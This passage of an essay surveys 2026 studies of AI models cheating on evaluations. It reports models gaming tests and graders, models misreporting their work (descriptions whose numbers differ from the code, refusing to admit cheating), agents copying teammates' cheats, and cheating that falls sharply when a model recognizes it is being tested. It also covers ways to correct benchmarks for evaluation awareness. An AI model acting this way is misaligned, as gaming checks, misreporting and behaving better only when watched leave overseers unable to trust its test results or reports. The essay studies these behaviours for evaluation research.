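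Some results count how many models cheated at least once. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. This kind of result depends heavily on how many times each model runs. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 10% chance of cheating at least once in ten runs and a 72% chance in 125. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. This concerns AISI partly because a model that exploits a test can appear to have an ability it lacks.

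A pass can be invalid even if the model does nothing wrong. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the software security company Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data. These solutions might work, but they are weak evidence that the model can fix code it hasn't seen before.

Social influence can also raise the rate of cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents had no record of their teammates' work and knew that anything passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which is hard to explain as pursuit of approval alone. Some may have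 imitated whatever their teammates had done.

| Source | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Kouremetis | Passing by finding the flag illegitimately | Successful attempts | 37.1% across 22 models |
| Constantin | Any cheating on the cyber tests | Models | Five out of five |
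| Vaid | Cheating to pass an automated check | Agents | 33% with an empty record, 94% after an accepted cheat |

Each of these measures could be sensible for some purpose. A company that runs agents on shared computers should care about deleted files, while someone comparing models' hacking skills should care about invalid passes. None of them measures reward-seeking, since reward-seeking and cheating can each occur without the other. "Cheating" needs a systematized concept as much as "clinical usefulness" does.

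### Cheating less in a benchmark

Two benchmarks can give different results for the same models, even when both set traps for agents. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). On an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

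The post also describes an experiment that added one line to the start of the prompt in a honeypot, an environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work "very tentative", since it took only a couple of days. Testing is expensive, so the post reports just one change to the prompt, which the author chose because it seemed the most revealing of several from an earlier study. The added line is also unlike anything in a normal task. The original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but the author changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

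The drop has at least three possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. It may be reward-seeking and have inferred that this benchmark rewards good behavior. Or the line may have clarified the task, since a model that had considered the shortcut acceptable could reasonably reconsider once it learned that the test was about behavior. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by changing the line, for instance to describe a benchmark that measures speed, or to prohibit the shortcut without mentioning a test. If a plain prohibition worked equally well, the result would be much less worrying.

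When Kouremetis added increasingly strict instructions against cheating, cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the strictest prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

Despite its low rate on most honeypots, Fable 5.2 was still dishonest in other ways. At first, peralice thought the automated grader was wrongly accusing the model, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences mattered. The model also exploited accidental flaws in a separate programming task. It seemed to peralice that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

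### What this does to the validity of cheating tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a benchmark partly measures how recognizable it is. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognizes a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes half the scenarios, its measured rate is 20.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 90% of the scenarios, the measured rate falls to 9.7%. This construct-irrelevant variance makes the newer model look safer, although it would cheat just as often in situations it doesn't recognize as tests.

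Developers could correct for this if they knew how often recognition changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema found little or no estimate of whether that awareness had made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much, which readers would need to know to adjust the results.

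More realistic tests are a partial solution. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, placed coding tasks inside the codebases that Google's alignment researchers use. Gemini models rarely showed signs of recognizing a test, and did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. But scheming, meaning the pursuit of a model's own goals against its developers' wishes, differs from taking a shortcut to pass a test, so a low rate of scheming doesn't establish a low rate of shortcut-taking.

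A high cheating rate is still informative, because a model that cheats when it could suspect a test may well cheat elsewhere. This gives some support to the view reported in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior where the stakes are higher. Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the model rarely cheated in those scenarios, but finding out why would require changing what it believes about them.

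### Would an accurate reward make the difference harmless?

An accurate reward makes it less important whether a model pursues the task or the grade, though the difference still matters. If the grader rewards exactly what patients need, even an assistant that pursues the grade has reason to provide it. Accuracy also removes the cases in which training rewards a model for choosing the grade over the task. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes such a case from Fable 5.2's training. The model's reasoning identified a published answer as wrong but indicated that the answer key would probably reward it anyway, so answering honestly could have lowered the model's score. A correct key would have removed this conflict.

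Now suppose a clinic installs the medical assistant along with a monitor that flags long answers for review. A reward-seeking assistant might conclude that short answers now earn approval and leave out the signs of bleeding, even though the grader used in training was perfectly accurate. The monitor doesn't have to work that way, as long as the assistant believes it does. In the o3 experiment, the two copies of the late checkpoint had the same training up to that point, and different beliefs about the grader were enough to move the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%. An accurate reward therefore makes reward-seeking harmless only while the model's beliefs about its graders are also accurate.

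Højmark and colleagues argue that even with a perfect grader, a model could behave badly where grading is absent or no longer influences it. Their experiments didn't test this, and the assistant might still behave well, either because it keeps its good habits or because it assumes that someone could always be checking. But the developer couldn't tell from its training scores which to expect. If 1% of a million conversations seemed ungraded to the assistant, and it left out a necessary warning in half of those, 5,000 patients would not get the warning. A test made up only of conversations that seemed graded would not detect these omissions.

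The argument that pursuing the grade is harmless is therefore strongest for an assistant with a narrow job and permanent, accurate monitoring that it knows about. It is much weaker for an agent that works in many settings, since nobody can build an accurate grader for all of them in advance.

Defining clinical usefulness first improves what the grader rewards, so pursuing the grade and pursuing the task lead to different answers on fewer prompts. It doesn't determine which of the two the model learns to pursue. In the o3 experiment, the meaning of keeping a promise was clear and the documents stated plainly that the leadership wanted honesty, but the late checkpoint still broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader would reward something else.

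The definition is still useful for finding out what the model has learned, because it identifies behaviors, such as listing the signs of bleeding, that the developer wants regardless of who is grading. The developer could make two copies of each of several training checkpoints, then train one copy on documents saying the grader rewards those behaviors and the other on documents saying it doesn't. If the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviors grows from earlier to later checkpoints, rising scores on the definition are weaker evidence that the assistant will follow it once the grader changes. The developer should discard the copies afterwards because they were trained on false documents.
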